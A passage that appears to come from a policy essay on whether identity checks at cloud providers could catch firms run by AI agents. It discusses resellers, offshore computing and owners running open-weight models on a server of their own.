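Newer efforts have focused on limiting China's access to advanced chips. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned cloud providers that they might need a licence to let certain foreign customers train AI models for military use. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use such chips over the internet, and sent it to the Senate. Neither measure is aimed at companies that use ordinary AI models for commercial work such as selling heaters.

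The 2024 proposal would have missed many automated firms anyway, because it covered only foreign customers. The heater importer's owner could be American, or a foreign owner could pay an American to open the account. The proposal did have one advantage over a bank's check, because the provider can see where its customer logs in from. The provider would have reason to question an account in the name of a woman in Ohio that someone always manages from abroad. But the North Korean IT workers' trick of keeping a laptop in an American home would get round this check too.

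### Resellers, foreign providers and a computer in the back room

A reseller buys computing in bulk and rents it out in smaller amounts. The large provider sees one busy account, even if a hundred firms use it, and only the reseller can tell them apart. The Commerce Department tried to address this by making resellers check their customers too. Those checks would have been only as good as the least careful reseller's, and a large provider has little reason to drop a careless reseller that pays its bills.

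Computing is also easy to move abroad, because AI agents can run in any country with a decent internet connection. The extra delay is a fraction of a second, which doesn't matter to a firm that waits a day for a factory to answer an email. If the United States required identity checks and other countries didn't, honest firms would comply, but some others would move their computing abroad.

An owner can also avoid renting altogether. Developers of open-weight models publish the files needed to run them, so anyone with suitable hardware can use one without an account, and the developer can't withdraw it. A server with eight powerful AI chips draws about 10 kW, as much as eight homes. It would fit in the back room of the small shop and raise the shop's electricity use to five times the usual level. A utility might assume the increase came from a baker's oven. Nobody outside the firm would have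 a copy of the agents' instructions, so an investigator would have to find the server and seize it before the owner wiped it.

The price of such a server, which can be several hundred thousand dollars, will discourage some of this. The importer's first shipment of heaters cost $40,000. But smaller open-weight models run on a desktop computer that costs a few thousand dollars, and one of them may be good enough to reorder heaters.
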